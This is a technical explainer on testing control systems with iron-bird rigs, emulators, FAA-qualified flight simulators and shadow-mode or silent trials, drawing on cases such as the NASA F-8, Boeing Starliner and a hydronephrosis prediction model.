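JetZero, an American company building a demonstrator for an all-wing airliner, divides the work among three laboratories. In the flying qualities laboratory, pilots and engineers develop the control laws using a simulation of the whole aircraft. The laws then go to an integration test facility, which contains the real flight computers, pilot controls and other electronics. The third laboratory is an iron bird. According to a company announcement in AviationPros, JetZero runs the laboratories while it builds the airframe, so that the systems are ready when the airframe is. Because the demonstrator uses components that already fly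 on other airliners, the main challenge is integrating them.

The rig remains useful after the first flight. Engineers can use it to reproduce a fault found in service without grounding an aircraft, and they need it to check changes. *The NASA Integrated Test Facility and Its Impact on Flight Research* (Mackall, Pickett and colleagues, 1988) reports 240 change requests during flight tests of an experimental F-16's control system, most of them for software. Developing the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 produced more than 700. After each change, engineers have to test the new function and confirm that the unchanged ones still work.

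### Faults between working parts

Two systems that share a supply can each pass every test alone and still fail when they run together. A hydraulic actuator with a piston area of 20 square centimetres, moving at 10 centimetres per second, needs 200 cubic centimetres of oil per second, or 12 litres per minute. Five of them moving control surfaces at once need 60 litres per minute, and retracting the landing gear just after take-off might need another 50. A pump that delivers 90 litres per minute can supply either system but not both. If the shortage affects them equally, the control surfaces slow to about 82 per cent of their intended speed. The flight computers' commands then take effect late, and as with the sliding table, enough lag can make a stable loop unstable. Designers use valves that give the flight controls priority, and the rig shows whether these valves work when everything moves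 at once.

Electrical systems compete in a similar way, and one failure can set off another. Suppose an engine-driven hydraulic pump fails and an electric pump starts in its place. The electric pump's motor draws several times its normal current as it starts, which lowers the supply voltage. A flight computer on the same supply then restarts, so the aircraft loses a computer because of a hydraulic fault. The motor and the computer may both have passed their own tests on steady laboratory supplies.

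Friction and free play, the slack in mechanical joints, also change how a loop behaves. With half a millimetre of slack between an actuator and a control surface, very small actuator movements don't move the surface. The controller keeps increasing its command until it has taken up the slack. The surface then moves too far, and the controller has to cross the slack again in the other direction, which can produce a small continuous oscillation. The pilot's controls can have similar problems. Deets, in *Design and Development Experience with a Digital Fly-by-Wire Control System*, reports that disconnecting the F-8's mechanical linkage left the stick too loose from side to side, and the engineers had to add a damper.

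Computers that back each other up can disagree without either being faulty. The F-8 had a digital control system and an analogue backup, and both kept a value for the trim, a steady adjustment that saves the pilot from holding the stick off centre. The digital system checked the trim button every 90 milliseconds. The backup changed its value only after a capacitor had charged, which took about 175 milliseconds. A press of 120 milliseconds therefore changed the trim in the digital system but not in the backup. Deets reports that the two values were far apart after long flights on the backup with many presses of the button. If the systems differed too much, a comparator stopped the pilot from switching back to the digital one. Extra connections between the systems could have solved the problem but would have created new ways to fail. NASA instead changed the procedure and had the control room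 watch the values.

### What NASA found on the F-8 rig

The F-8 was a demanding test of the iron bird because NASA removed the mechanical linkage between the pilot and the control surfaces before the first flight in May 1972. The primary control system was a single guidance computer from the Apollo programme. With no mechanical backup, the engineers had to gain confidence in the new system on the ground.

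The computer recognised only 45 positions between a centred stick and full deflection. In an earlier simulation with some of the real hardware, pilots had used a hand controller from the lunar module, and its own characteristics had hidden the coarse steps. On the iron bird, with the real stick, the engineers noticed the problem immediately. The computer's commands changed in steps, and each step jolted the actuators. Filtering the commands would have made the control loop worse, so the engineers filtered the pilot's input instead.

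They put the filter into the main program just before the manufacturer wove that program into a wire memory, which nobody could alter afterwards. The coarse steps still caused trouble. NASA had to limit the conditions in which the aircraft flew, and Bairnsfather reports that after the first flight the team added another program to shape the stick's response.

Another fault lay between the computer and the unit that converted its signals. When the computer detected certain malfunctions, it restarted and quickly restored its outputs, but a filter in the converter interfered with this recovery. The team found the problem in early iron bird runs and redesigned the restart routine.

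The engineers also made a version of the flight program that could hold any chosen on-off signal on or off. While a pilot flew the rig, a test engineer typed in a failure. Some failures were hazardous only in combination with a pilot's normal reaction, and the engineers first discovered these with a pilot in the closed loop. The main memory was already in production by early 1972, when the piloted runs revealed problems with certain computer failures. The team had to fit a correction into the small changeable memory, and this correction was much harder to design and check than a change to the main program would have been.

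In 42 flights totalling 58 hours, the digital control system had no software or hardware failures. NASA then built a second version with three digital computers. Jarvis and Szalai, in *Ground and Flight Test Experience with a Triply Redundant Digital Fly-by-Wire Control*, report almost a year of verification and 1,750 operating hours before its first flight. The team had greatly underestimated this work. Most of the changes came after the team first connected all the subsystems, when effects appeared that nobody had been able to identify early in the design.

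Engineers did 98 per cent of the software verification, 90 per cent of the failure demonstrations and 75 per cent of the system integration tests on the iron bird, and the rest on the aircraft. In more than 80 missions, a computer failed on four flights. Each time the other two took over as designed, which is good evidence that the failure tests worked. But engineers discovered software errors after the flights had begun. None of these errors ended a flight, although Jarvis and Szalai acknowledge that one could have, given the right sequence of events.

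### What the rig lacks

The loads on a rig come from a model of the airflow. If the model underestimates the force on a rudder at high speed, the loading actuator will push too gently, and a weak rudder actuator will pass the test even though the rig's hydraulics are real.

A rig also does not bend the way an aircraft does. During fast flight, the signal from the F-8's rudder pedals shifted by one step, apparently because the airframe was distorting. Bairnsfather notes that neither the iron bird nor the earlier analysis could have shown this. The team changed the software to ignore a shift of a single step. Tests for resonance between the controls and the structure also needed the real aircraft, and NASA ran all of them on it.

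NASA later built a facility at its Dryden centre in California that could connect a complete aircraft to a flight simulation. It cost $22.5 million and opened in October 1992, according to NASA's *Walter C. Williams Research Aircraft Integration Facility* (2003). The building supplied electricity, cooling air and hydraulic pressure, initially from three pumps that could together deliver about 400 litres per minute. The facility could reproduce every function of flight except running the engines.

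Mackall and colleagues describe the connection used for the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. An interface added simulated sensor signals to those from the aircraft's real sensors, so the flight computers received both the calculated motion of the aircraft and the real vibration of its structure. Engineers could then amplify the real signals until the structure began to resonate. If resonance began at twice the normal signal strength, for instance, the loop had a safety factor of two. The X-15 mockup lacked this path from the vibrating structure to the sensors. However, the X-29 was tested in a hangar, and an aircraft resting on its wheels does not vibrate exactly as it does in the air.

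The hangar is also warm and at ground-level pressure. Hydraulic oil thickens in the cold, and thin air carries less heat away from electronics. Engineers can test individual parts in climate chambers, but these tests do not show how a whole system of cold pipes and pumps will behave.

Pilots on a rig know they cannot crash, and they have less to look at than in flight. The first F-8 rig showed them a simple horizon on a television screen. In flight, pilots of the second version found the roll control extremely sensitive near the centre of the stick during precise tasks such as formation flying. Jarvis and Szalai report that the control laws needed several refinements.

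### An emulator in place of the real controller

In December 2019 Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. The capsule has a crew module, which returns to Earth, and a service module, which carries thrusters and separates before re-entry. While the two modules are joined, computers in the crew module command the thrusters. After separation, a controller in the service module has to fire the thrusters to move that module out of the way.

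The software needs a different "jet map" for each situation to identify the thrusters and valves. Boeing had based the controller on one from another programme. According to SpaceNews, the interface documents included only the map for the joined spacecraft. With the wrong map, the service module could have struck the crew module and damaged its heat shield.

Boeing tested this part of the software before launch with an emulator, because the real controller was in New Mexico for thruster test firings. The emulator also lacked the correct map, so the software passed. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* attributes this explanation to John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager.

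Engineers found the error because something else went wrong. Starliner had set its clock from the rocket's computer too early in the countdown, so the clock was 11 hours off and the capsule missed the engine firing that should have put it into orbit. Controllers sent commands to correct this, but the capsule used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. Engineers then searched the software for other mistakes. By then the real controller was back in the laboratory, and they found the wrong map when they ran the separation sequence on it. They sent a correction about three hours before landing, and the modules separated safely.

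Boeing had missed the clock error because it tested the mission in pieces. Its joint simulations with the rocket's maker ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, only minutes before the missed firing was due. Mulholland defended the choice, pointing out that a single run from launch to docking takes more than 25 hours. Shorter runs allow more repetitions, but each starts from conditions the testers chose. If they start a piece with a correct clock, they will not find a clock error that would have carried over from the previous piece.

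NASA classed the events as a "high visibility close call", and its joint review with Boeing called for emulators "similar enough to the actual flight system" to expose problems. How similar an emulator must be depends on what is being tested. One that only accepts commands and returns plausible replies may be enough to test message timing. To test whether the right thruster fires, engineers need the controller's own map, or one that somebody has checked independently. SpaceNews reports that Boeing would specify the laboratory hardware for every future test. The team can also use those specifications to identify which tests to repeat when a missing part comes back.

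The completed review made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation, according to Via Satellite (2020). Boeing and NASA began rehearsing whole missions on the ground, using the flight software, communications and simulated sensor data. NASA describes one rehearsal before the first crewed flight that ran from launch preparations to landing. That flight, in June 2024, had problems with the propulsion system and lasted 93 days instead of the planned 8 to 14. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) lists hardware failures and gaps in qualification among the causes. The rehearsals would not necessarily have revealed either, because they used simulated sensor data.

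## Qualifying a simulator so that its results count

Aviation regulators have spent decades deciding how closely a simulator must match the real aircraft for training in it to count. Airlines want to train pilots in simulators because this is cheaper and safer than using aircraft. Regulators give credit for particular tasks, so once a simulator has passed the tests for a task, such as landing in a crosswind, pilots may train for it in the simulator instead of the aircraft.

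### From supplement to replacement

For many years the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines use simulators to supplement training in the aircraft, but not to replace it completely. In 1980 it added Appendix H to its airline rules. According to the FAA (2006), this allowed airlines to do up to 100 per cent of the required training and checking (the tests that working pilots must pass at intervals) in a simulator, depending on the simulator's level.

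Training entirely in a simulator is usually called zero-flight-time training. A pilot who already flies one type of airliner learns another this way, and first flies the real aircraft on a scheduled flight beside a training captain.

Appendix H covered only the larger airlines. Other operators needed exemptions, each with slightly different conditions, and the FAA found the exemptions hard to manage as they grew in number. In 2006 it published Part 60, a single set of rules for anyone who uses a simulator to meet FAA training requirements.

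The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), a consolidated edition of the rules, grades full flight simulators from A to D. All four levels have a replica cockpit, a moving platform and a simulated outside view. The table gives some of the minimum requirements.

| Level | Platform movement | Outside view | Longest added delay | Normal take-offs and landings | Full stalls and upset recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
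| A | Pitch, roll, up and down | 45° by 30° for each pilot | 300 ms | No credit | No credit |
| B | Pitch, roll, up and down | 45° by 30° for each pilot | 300 ms | Recurrent training only | No credit |
| C | All three rotations and all three straight-line movements | 176° by 36° | 100 ms for motion and instruments, 120 ms for the view | Credit | Credit, after extra tests |
| D | As level C, with vibrations checked against the aircraft | 176° by 36° | As level C | Credit | Credit, after extra tests |

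The credit pilots get for work in a simulator depends on what the simulator can reproduce. Close to a runway, the ground changes the airflow around the wings, which alters lift and drag. A level A simulator does not have to include this ground effect, so pilots get no credit for landing in one. They can still use it for steep turns, instrument approaches and many emergencies, because these don't depend on ground effect.

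### How a simulator qualifies

The process starts with flight tests of the real aircraft, usually by its manufacturer. For each manoeuvre, the testers record the pilot's control inputs, the weather, and the aircraft's weight and balance, so that others can reproduce the conditions in the simulator. eCFR's *Part 60—Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) warns that inexperienced suppliers often leave out the initial conditions, and the FAA has had to refuse such data.

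The airline or training centre responsible for the simulator, called its sponsor, then runs the same manoeuvres in it. For levels C and D, it must be possible to run the tests automatically and also to fly each one by hand. The sponsor puts the simulator's results beside the flight data in a document called the qualification test guide.

The simulator passes a test if the differences are within set tolerances. The FAA allows some difference because neither the mathematical model nor the flight data are exact. These are four of the tests in the 2016 edition:

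| Test | Permitted difference from the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Normal climb | Airspeed 3 knots; rate of climb 0.5 m/s or 5% |
| Normal landing | Airspeed 3 knots; pitch angle and angle of attack 1.5°; height 3 m or 10% |
| Stopping with wheel brakes on a dry runway, in up to 1,220 m | Time 1.5 s or 5%; distance 61 m or 10%, whichever is smaller |
| Approach to a stall, levels A and B | Airspeed at the stall warning 3 knots; pitch, bank and angle of attack 2° |

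The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. Where there are two values, the sponsor may use the more generous one unless the table specifies otherwise, as it does for stopping distance.

Suppose an aircraft touches down at 74 m/s (144 knots) and brakes evenly to a stop in 27 seconds, travelling half of 74 × 27, or 999 metres. The simulator brakes just as hard, but its brakes take hold one second late, so it rolls 74 metres further and stops after 28 seconds and 1,073 metres. The 1-second difference in time is within the permitted 1.5 seconds, but the 74-metre difference in distance exceeds the permitted 61 metres, so the simulator fails the test.

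An engineer could make this run pass by strengthening the simulated brakes, but the brakes would still respond late. To discourage such fixes, the FAA doesn't accept a model that is correct only at the test points, and it requires data for two landing weights.

The limits on delay matter because the pilot and the simulated aircraft form a closed loop. If a pilot makes small corrections that repeat every three seconds, an extra delay of 300 milliseconds is a tenth of that cycle, or 36 degrees of lag, while 100 milliseconds adds 12 degrees. As with the sliding table, more lag makes overshooting more likely, and a pilot could learn to move the controls too gently to compensate. The pilot also must not see the instruments respond before the platform starts to move.

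Pilots also judge the simulator, because no list of measurements covers everything that happens in a training session. A pilot qualified on the aircraft flies the listed tasks for the sponsor and confirms that the simulator handles like the aircraft. An FAA pilot then makes a separate assessment. These subjective tests can reveal a misplaced switch or a mistimed warning, even if every plotted curve is within tolerance.

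If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a statement of qualification that gives its level and lists the tasks it may be used for. The sponsor must display the statement in or beside the simulator. A simulator can fail a test and still qualify. For example, one that misses the level D sound tolerances may qualify at level C. Once the simulator is qualified, the airline needs separate approval to use it in its training programme.

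Qualification has to be kept up:

- Someone must check that the simulator works within the 24 hours before it is used.
- The sponsor inspects it four times a year and completes all the objective tests every year.
- The FAA normally evaluates it every 12 months, in a session of about four hours with 8 to 15 of the objective tests. Sponsors with good quality management can have up to 36 months between evaluations.
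- The sponsor normally has 30 days to repair a broken part, and until then nobody may get credit for a task that needs it.
- If the sponsor moves the simulator to another location, however near, the qualification lapses until the FAA has tested it again or decided that this is unnecessary.

Pilots often begin training on a new type of aircraft several months before it enters service, when the final flight data do not exist yet. The FAA can then grant the simulator an interim qualification based on the manufacturer's predictions and limited flight tests. The interim qualification normally expires after two years, and the sponsor must apply again within a year of receiving the final data.

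### Where the credit ends

A flight simulator's validated envelope is the range of conditions that its data support. The simulator can keep calculating outside that range, and the pilot may not notice because the cockpit still moves and the instruments still show plausible values.

For years, airline training mostly stayed inside this envelope. Pilots practised the approach to a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift, and recovered at the first warning. Simulator tests matched this training. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016) explains that the tests generally covered the speeds at which a stall occurred and paid little attention to how the aircraft handled after the warning.

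In 2010 Congress required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft pitches or banks far beyond its normal range. The FAA added this training to its rules in 2013, along with recovery from bounced landings and more practice in gusty crosswinds, and required airlines to use simulators for it. But the FAA had concluded that many existing simulators might not represent the aircraft well enough. It also listed accidents to which poor simulator fidelity might have contributed, including the crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 in 2009.

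The 2016 rule therefore added standards for these tasks and for flying with ice on the aircraft. For full stalls, the model must extend at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack at which the pilot can clearly tell that the aircraft has stalled. CAE, a simulator manufacturer, thought this unnecessary in some cases, because a correct recovery reduces the angle immediately. But trainees don't always recover correctly at first, and the FAA didn't want the model to end abruptly when they made a mistake.

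Whether the Colgan accident falls within the proposed 10-degree range depends on where the range begins. The wing stalled at an angle of attack of about 14 degrees. At about 17.5 degrees, a stick pusher moved the control column forward to lower the nose, and the pilot pulled against it. The angle eventually reached about 27 degrees. US accident investigators counted this as 13 degrees beyond the stall, outside the proposed range. The FAA counted from the angle at which the stick pusher activated, which made it about 10 degrees. It also said that the aircraft reached the peak angle only after the pilot had responded wrongly for 30 seconds, and that an instructor should stop the exercise well before then.

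Simulators have gained credit for new tasks, such as stalls and icing, on less evidence than for a normal landing. The evidence is weaker beyond the stall because flight tests there are dangerous and the aircraft may not behave the same way twice. On the approach to a stall, the simulator has to match the aircraft's pitch, bank and angle of attack within 2 degrees. Between the stall warning and the stall itself, the 2 degrees apply only to pitch and angle of attack, while roll and yaw rates need only the correct trend and magnitude. Past the stall, the simulator only has to show the correct trend, with no numerical tolerances. A pilot with suitable experience also has to judge the result. For icing, the FAA doesn't require flight-test data. The sponsor runs a stall with and without simulated ice and shows that the differences are representative, such as a stall at a lower angle of attack.

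For upset training, the instructor must be able to see during the manoeuvre whether the simulator is still inside its validated envelope. A typical display plots angle of attack against sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side) and marks how well the data support the model in each region. This helps the instructor avoid praising a recovery that worked only because the model was wrong.

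The remaining changes were smaller. The simulator now has to show the effects of touching the ground at an abnormal angle, such as a tail strike after a bounce. It also has to produce gusts strong enough to push the aircraft off the runway unless the pilot reacts.

Sponsors had until March 2019 to qualify existing simulators for the new tasks. The FAA estimated that modifying them for the new training would cost $72.7 million. Full stall qualification is optional, but without it, stall exercises in the simulator have to end at the stall warning.

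### Whether more fidelity means better training

All these tests measure how closely a simulator resembles an aircraft, not whether pilots who train in it then fly better. When the FAA was preparing Part 60, a member of the public asked for statistics proving that simulator training had reduced accidents. The FAA provided none and replied that the rule did not require anyone to use simulators.

The argument has been sharpest over motion, because moving platforms are expensive and can reproduce only part of what a pilot feels. Suppose an aircraft accelerates along the runway at 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. A platform with one metre of travel can match this for about a second before it runs out of room. To sustain the sensation, it tilts backwards by about 11.5 degrees, so that gravity presses the pilot into the seat back. But the pilot may feel the platform rotate, which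 the real aircraft doesn't do at this point.

The current rules in the eCFR describe motion as essential in helping the pilot control the aircraft, particularly when something outside disturbs it. They also state that tilting the platform produces rotations that don't occur in the aircraft, and advise keeping these as small as possible.

The FAA still gives some credit for training devices without motion. Its 2016 rule created a new level of high-fidelity, fixed-base device and approved it for more tasks than earlier fixed-base devices.

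### Europe's move away from single levels

A single qualification level hides differences between simulators. One that fails only its sound tests and one with several weaknesses may both end up at level C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is replacing this approach. *Task to Tool* (2026), from the trade publisher Halldale, reports that the new European framework bases qualification on training capabilities instead of device categories. An airline would start from the training task and choose a simulator with the capabilities that task needs. EASA calls the capability profile of a flight simulation training device (FSTD) its "FSTD Capability Signature", according to Halldale's *Lufthansa and Simaero on the Future of Aviation Training* (2026).

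The change complicates regulation in countries that accept European certificates. Mark Dransfield argues in Halldale's *No Level D* (2026) that it leaves operators in Asia and the Pacific with an unresolved regulatory gap. If a country's rules give full credit to level D, its regulator presumably has to decide which European profiles deserve the same credit.

### Credit for testing a controller

All of this credit is for training people. A level D certificate doesn't show that a simulator is suitable for testing an autopilot or any other controller, although some of the same flight data may be useful for both purposes.

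A simulator that is good enough for pilots may not be good enough for testing a controller, partly because people adapt. The X-15 pilots could do without motion and a good outside view, but a controller has no experience to draw on when a signal is missing. A controller can also need tighter timing. A delay of 100 milliseconds is acceptable in what a pilot sees and feels, but the vibration that shook the X-15's tail repeated 13 times a second, so a sensor signal with that delay would arrive more than a full cycle late.

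The simulator may not contain the controller itself. Part 60 requires the simulated aircraft systems to represent the real ones functionally, and a sponsor can often meet this requirement with software that imitates a flight computer. Such software is enough to teach a pilot what the computer does, but not to find faults in the computer, as Boeing discovered with its Starliner emulator.

Engineers can still borrow the method by recording how the real plant responds to known commands, giving the simulated plant the same commands, and checking that the responses agree within tolerances set in advance. They should also state the range of conditions covered and repeat the comparison after changes. Ideally, they would add statistics on how well earlier simulated results predicted real ones.

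The tolerances have to depend on the question the test is meant to answer. The sliding table became unstable when the total delay exceeded 157 milliseconds, and with its real actuator the delay was 170. A tolerance of 20 milliseconds would allow a model with a delay of 150, and the simulated table would then settle at its target while the real one swung further and further from it. For the simulation to show the instability, the model's delay has to be within 13 milliseconds of the real one.

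## Running a new controller in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new system runs on live data instead of conditions that a modeller chose, but nothing acts on its commands. Car engineers also call this ghost mode. In medicine, where a doctor is usually in charge, it is commonly called a silent trial. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) points to a major gap in evidence of how medical AI performs where it is used, and silent trials are one way to collect that evidence.

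### Connecting the new system

Suppose a water company wants a new controller for the pump that fills a storage tank. The old controller holds the water at 3 metres by adjusting the pump's speed. The new one also forecasts demand and aims for 3.2 metres.

Engineers first copy the live inputs to the new controller. They should take the copy where the old controller receives its data, because a database further along may have had its gaps filled overnight. The new controller would then get cleaner data in the test than in service.

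They then block the outputs as close to the actuator as they can, so that the test covers as much of the new system as possible. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a separate mode for this. The sensors and computers are on and the driving software can run, but the car's electronics disconnect every actuator interface. A block in software alone is easier to get wrong, and test commands can reach the live system.

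A controller with a memory can look faulty in shadow mode even if it would work properly in real use. Suppose the new pump controller raises the speed by one percentage point per minute for every 0.1 metres the water is below its target. The old controller keeps the water at 3 metres, which is 0.2 metres below the new one's target, so the new one adds two points a minute and goes from 50 per cent to full speed in 25 minutes. If it had been controlling the pump, the water would have risen and the increase would have stopped. Engineers can prevent this false alarm by regularly resetting the new controller's stored speed to that of the real pump. With frequent resets, though, the log covers only the next step from each real situation, so a fault that builds up over many steps may not appear.

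### Comparing the decisions

The log should hold the inputs, both systems' decisions, the software version and the time each computation took. To line up the two systems' records, engineers need a common clock and must log both when a sensor measured each input and when the input arrived. For example, a laboratory might take a blood sample at 8:00 and send the result at 9:30. If the test system files the result under 8:00, the new software can use it an hour and a half before any doctor could have.

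Engineers also need to define what counts as one disagreement. If the new pump controller speeds up at 5:20 to prepare for the morning and the old one does so at 6:00, a minute-by-minute comparison produces 40 disagreements. All 40 come from a single difference in timing, so engineers should group them.

Reviewers can then sort the disagreements by consequence. A slightly different pump speed hardly matters, and an inefficient one wastes electricity. A command to stop the pump while the tank is nearly empty could cut off the supply, so reviewers should examine every such case. A random sample of the minor disagreements is enough. Reviewers should also check some cases where the systems agreed, because they can both be wrong. Reviewers will judge more fairly if they have only the information available at the time and don't know which system made which decision.

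For a car, a disagreement may be a difference between two paths. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) proposes replacing one vehicle in recorded or simulated traffic with the driving system. When the system's path differs from the original vehicle's by more than a set threshold, the simulation switches to a mode in which other road users respond to it. Testers can also go back to a moment before the paths separated and try more aggressive traffic from there. Disagreements from a live shadow run could be tested the same way, so that simulated traffic responds to the new controller's actions, which real traffic can't do in shadow mode.

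After fixing a fault, engineers repeat the run. They can replay the old log to check that the fault is gone, but they need new data to find out how well the corrected version works in general.

### What to settle beforehand

The version under test should stay fixed, because if developers keep adjusting the model during the run, the results come from a mixture of versions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a locked model for silent evaluation in medicine. It also recommends counting how often patients fall outside the groups the model supports.

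The length of a shadow run depends on which conditions it has to include. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London from January to June 2024. The run covered 1,052 admissions but left out half the year's seasons. The researchers totalled the results monthly, which makes a gradual decline easier to notice.

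If a rare event happens on average once every *m* days, and each occurrence is independent of the others, the chance that it does not happen in *d* days is e^(−*d*/*m*). For a pump that fails every 60 days on average, a 30-day run has a 61 per cent chance of including no failures. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, the run has to last about 180 days. If that is too long, testers can give the new system recorded or deliberately damaged inputs alongside the live ones. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented tests with difficult inputs, such as images badly distorted by metal implants, before an AI system's output reaches clinicians.

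The plan should define what counts as a serious disagreement before anyone looks at the results, because individual cases are easy to explain away afterwards. It should also name the people who must not see the new system's output, since an operator who sees it may follow it, and the log will then show agreement that the new system caused. In a hospital, the plan also needs a rule for what happens if someone reading the output notices an immediate danger to a patient.

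### What arrives with live data

Historical medical data is usually tidier than live hospital data, because staff may have filled in missing values days later and researchers may have dropped patients with incomplete records. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what silent evaluation adds to tests on past data: whether inputs arrive reliably, whether the pattern of missing values changes in real time, and whether delay or the number of alerts makes the system impractical.

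A program can fall behind during busy hours even if it has enough capacity for the day as a whole. A program that needs three minutes for each X-ray can process 480 a day. If a hospital takes 230 X-rays in eight working hours, the program finishes only 160 of them by the end of that period, and the last result comes three and a half hours later. A test on stored images would show that the program's answers were right but wouldn't reveal this delay.

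### The kidney model that stopped working

Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney due to poor drainage. It often goes away without treatment, but some of them have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually scan children with the condition by ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children need tests that involve radiation and a catheter. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto trained a model to estimate from ultrasound images which kidneys were obstructed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports what happened when they ran it on new patients.

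They measured it with the AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two obstructed kidneys score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unobstructed ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The obstructed kidney scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

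On a random fifth of the original data, the model's AUC was 0.90. The silent trial ran from August to December 2020. Doctors treated their patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions, and the researchers later noted which patients the doctors had chosen to operate on. The predictions had to stay hidden from the doctors because they were scored against the doctors' own decisions to operate. A doctor who operated because of a prediction would have made that prediction count as correct.

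The trial covered 523 kidney observations from 150 patients, and the AUC fell to 0.50. At the alarm threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney, including the 387 that were not obstructed. Because it also flagged all 136 obstructed ones, anyone who counted only missed cases would have found no errors.

The team suspected that three differences in the new data were hurting the model. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys was on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Setting all the ages to zero brought it to 0.57, and setting all the sides to zero brought it to 0.54.

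The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some fine detail to save space, while the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUC rose to 0.85. They could not have found this problem with the original test, because the model's training and test images had come from the same collection.

The team had found the remedy by experimenting on the first trial's data, so the 0.85 was not an independent result. They retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial with 711 observations from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91, or 0.92 without age and side. The version with age and side detected 97 per cent of the obstructed kidneys and correctly classified 54 per cent of the others as unobstructed. The model detected more than 90 per cent of the obstructed kidneys in every subgroup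 that Kwong and colleagues checked. This is weak evidence for some subgroups, such as girls, where the model detected every obstructed kidney but there were only six.

### Counting false alarms

Test collections often contain a far higher proportion of disease than a clinic sees, which makes alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. A silent trial can show how many alarms a system raises when disease is as common as it is in the clinic. For *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system in shadow mode at seven hospital organisations in Greater Manchester. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist.

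They ran it on 13,802 X-rays that family doctors had requested in June and July 2024, about 230 a day, and on X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. The table compares three choices and leaves out findings that are urgent for other reasons.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Past cancers flagged | New X-rays flagged | Flagged per day | Flagged X-rays per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
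| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 25 | 12 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 50 | 23 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 87 | 39 |

The clinicians chose the middle setting. About 82 per cent of its alarms would be correct in a test collection that was half cancers, compared with an estimated 4.4 per cent among the real referrals. That may be acceptable, since a false alarm only means that a radiologist reads a healthy patient's X-ray sooner, but too many extra urgent cases could delay other patients.

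For the last column, Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1 per cent of the new patients had a cancer visible on the X-ray, because two months was too short to learn which of them had cancer. If the true share were 0.5 per cent, the middle setting would flag about 45 X-rays for each cancer found, and if it were 2 per cent, about 11. The share of X-rays flagged is a direct count, so it doesn't depend on this assumption. The past cases included only cancers for which a radiologist had reported an abnormality, so they can't show whether the system would find cancers that radiologists miss.

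*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that met its criteria. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the system's output against the patients' actual conditions, as established in the clinic, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also paid less attention to how people would work with the system. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) quotes the researcher Lana Tikhomirov as saying that some trials used measures with no clinical value. Silent trials have no formal guidelines yet, though an international project called CANAIRI is preparing some.

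### Trying a tool without being in charge

The neglect of users comes partly from the method, because nobody can find out how doctors would use output they never see. *High Time for Pathology AI* accepts that silent running can reveal delays, incompatible data and technical failures, but notes that it cannot directly show whether the system reduces a pathologist's workload. One way round this is to give the tool to a second group of people who have no control over the live operation.

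Suppose an air traffic control centre wants to test a tool that helps controllers find aircraft whose paths may conflict. It could set up extra working positions that receive a copy of the live traffic data, while controllers at the normal positions direct the aircraft.

The people at the extra positions could judge whether the display is readable and whether the tool fits the way they work. But they could not instruct an aircraft to turn. It would fly on until a colleague at a live position dealt with the conflict, perhaps in another way and at another time, and the shadow team's plan would then be out of date. The team would also not have to answer pilots or worry about the consequences of a mistake. Such a test would therefore be much better for assessing usability than workload.

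To find out whether the tool lets controllers handle more traffic safely, the centre would have to let them direct aircraft with it. A cautious live trial would begin in low traffic. But if the tool is meant for heavy traffic, a good result there would be weak evidence, because controllers can manage a few aircraft well without it. A simulation with people acting as pilots can provide heavy traffic and let controllers direct it with the tool, so the centre may learn more about this question by going back to simulation than from the first live trials.

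### Logging what a car would have done

Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) describes a large use of shadow logging in cars. The company planned to let its cars brake on radar alone, without confirmation from the camera. Metal reflects radar strongly, so a discarded drinks can may look like a large obstacle. An overhead sign beyond a rise in the road can look like something the car is about to hit.

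At first the cars would not act on these signals. The computer would record when it would have braked, compare this with what the driver did, and upload the result. If several cars drove safely past the same object, Tesla would add its location to a list of harmless ones. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin to brake gently. The force would rise with the system's confidence that a collision was coming, reaching full braking at about 99.99 per cent.

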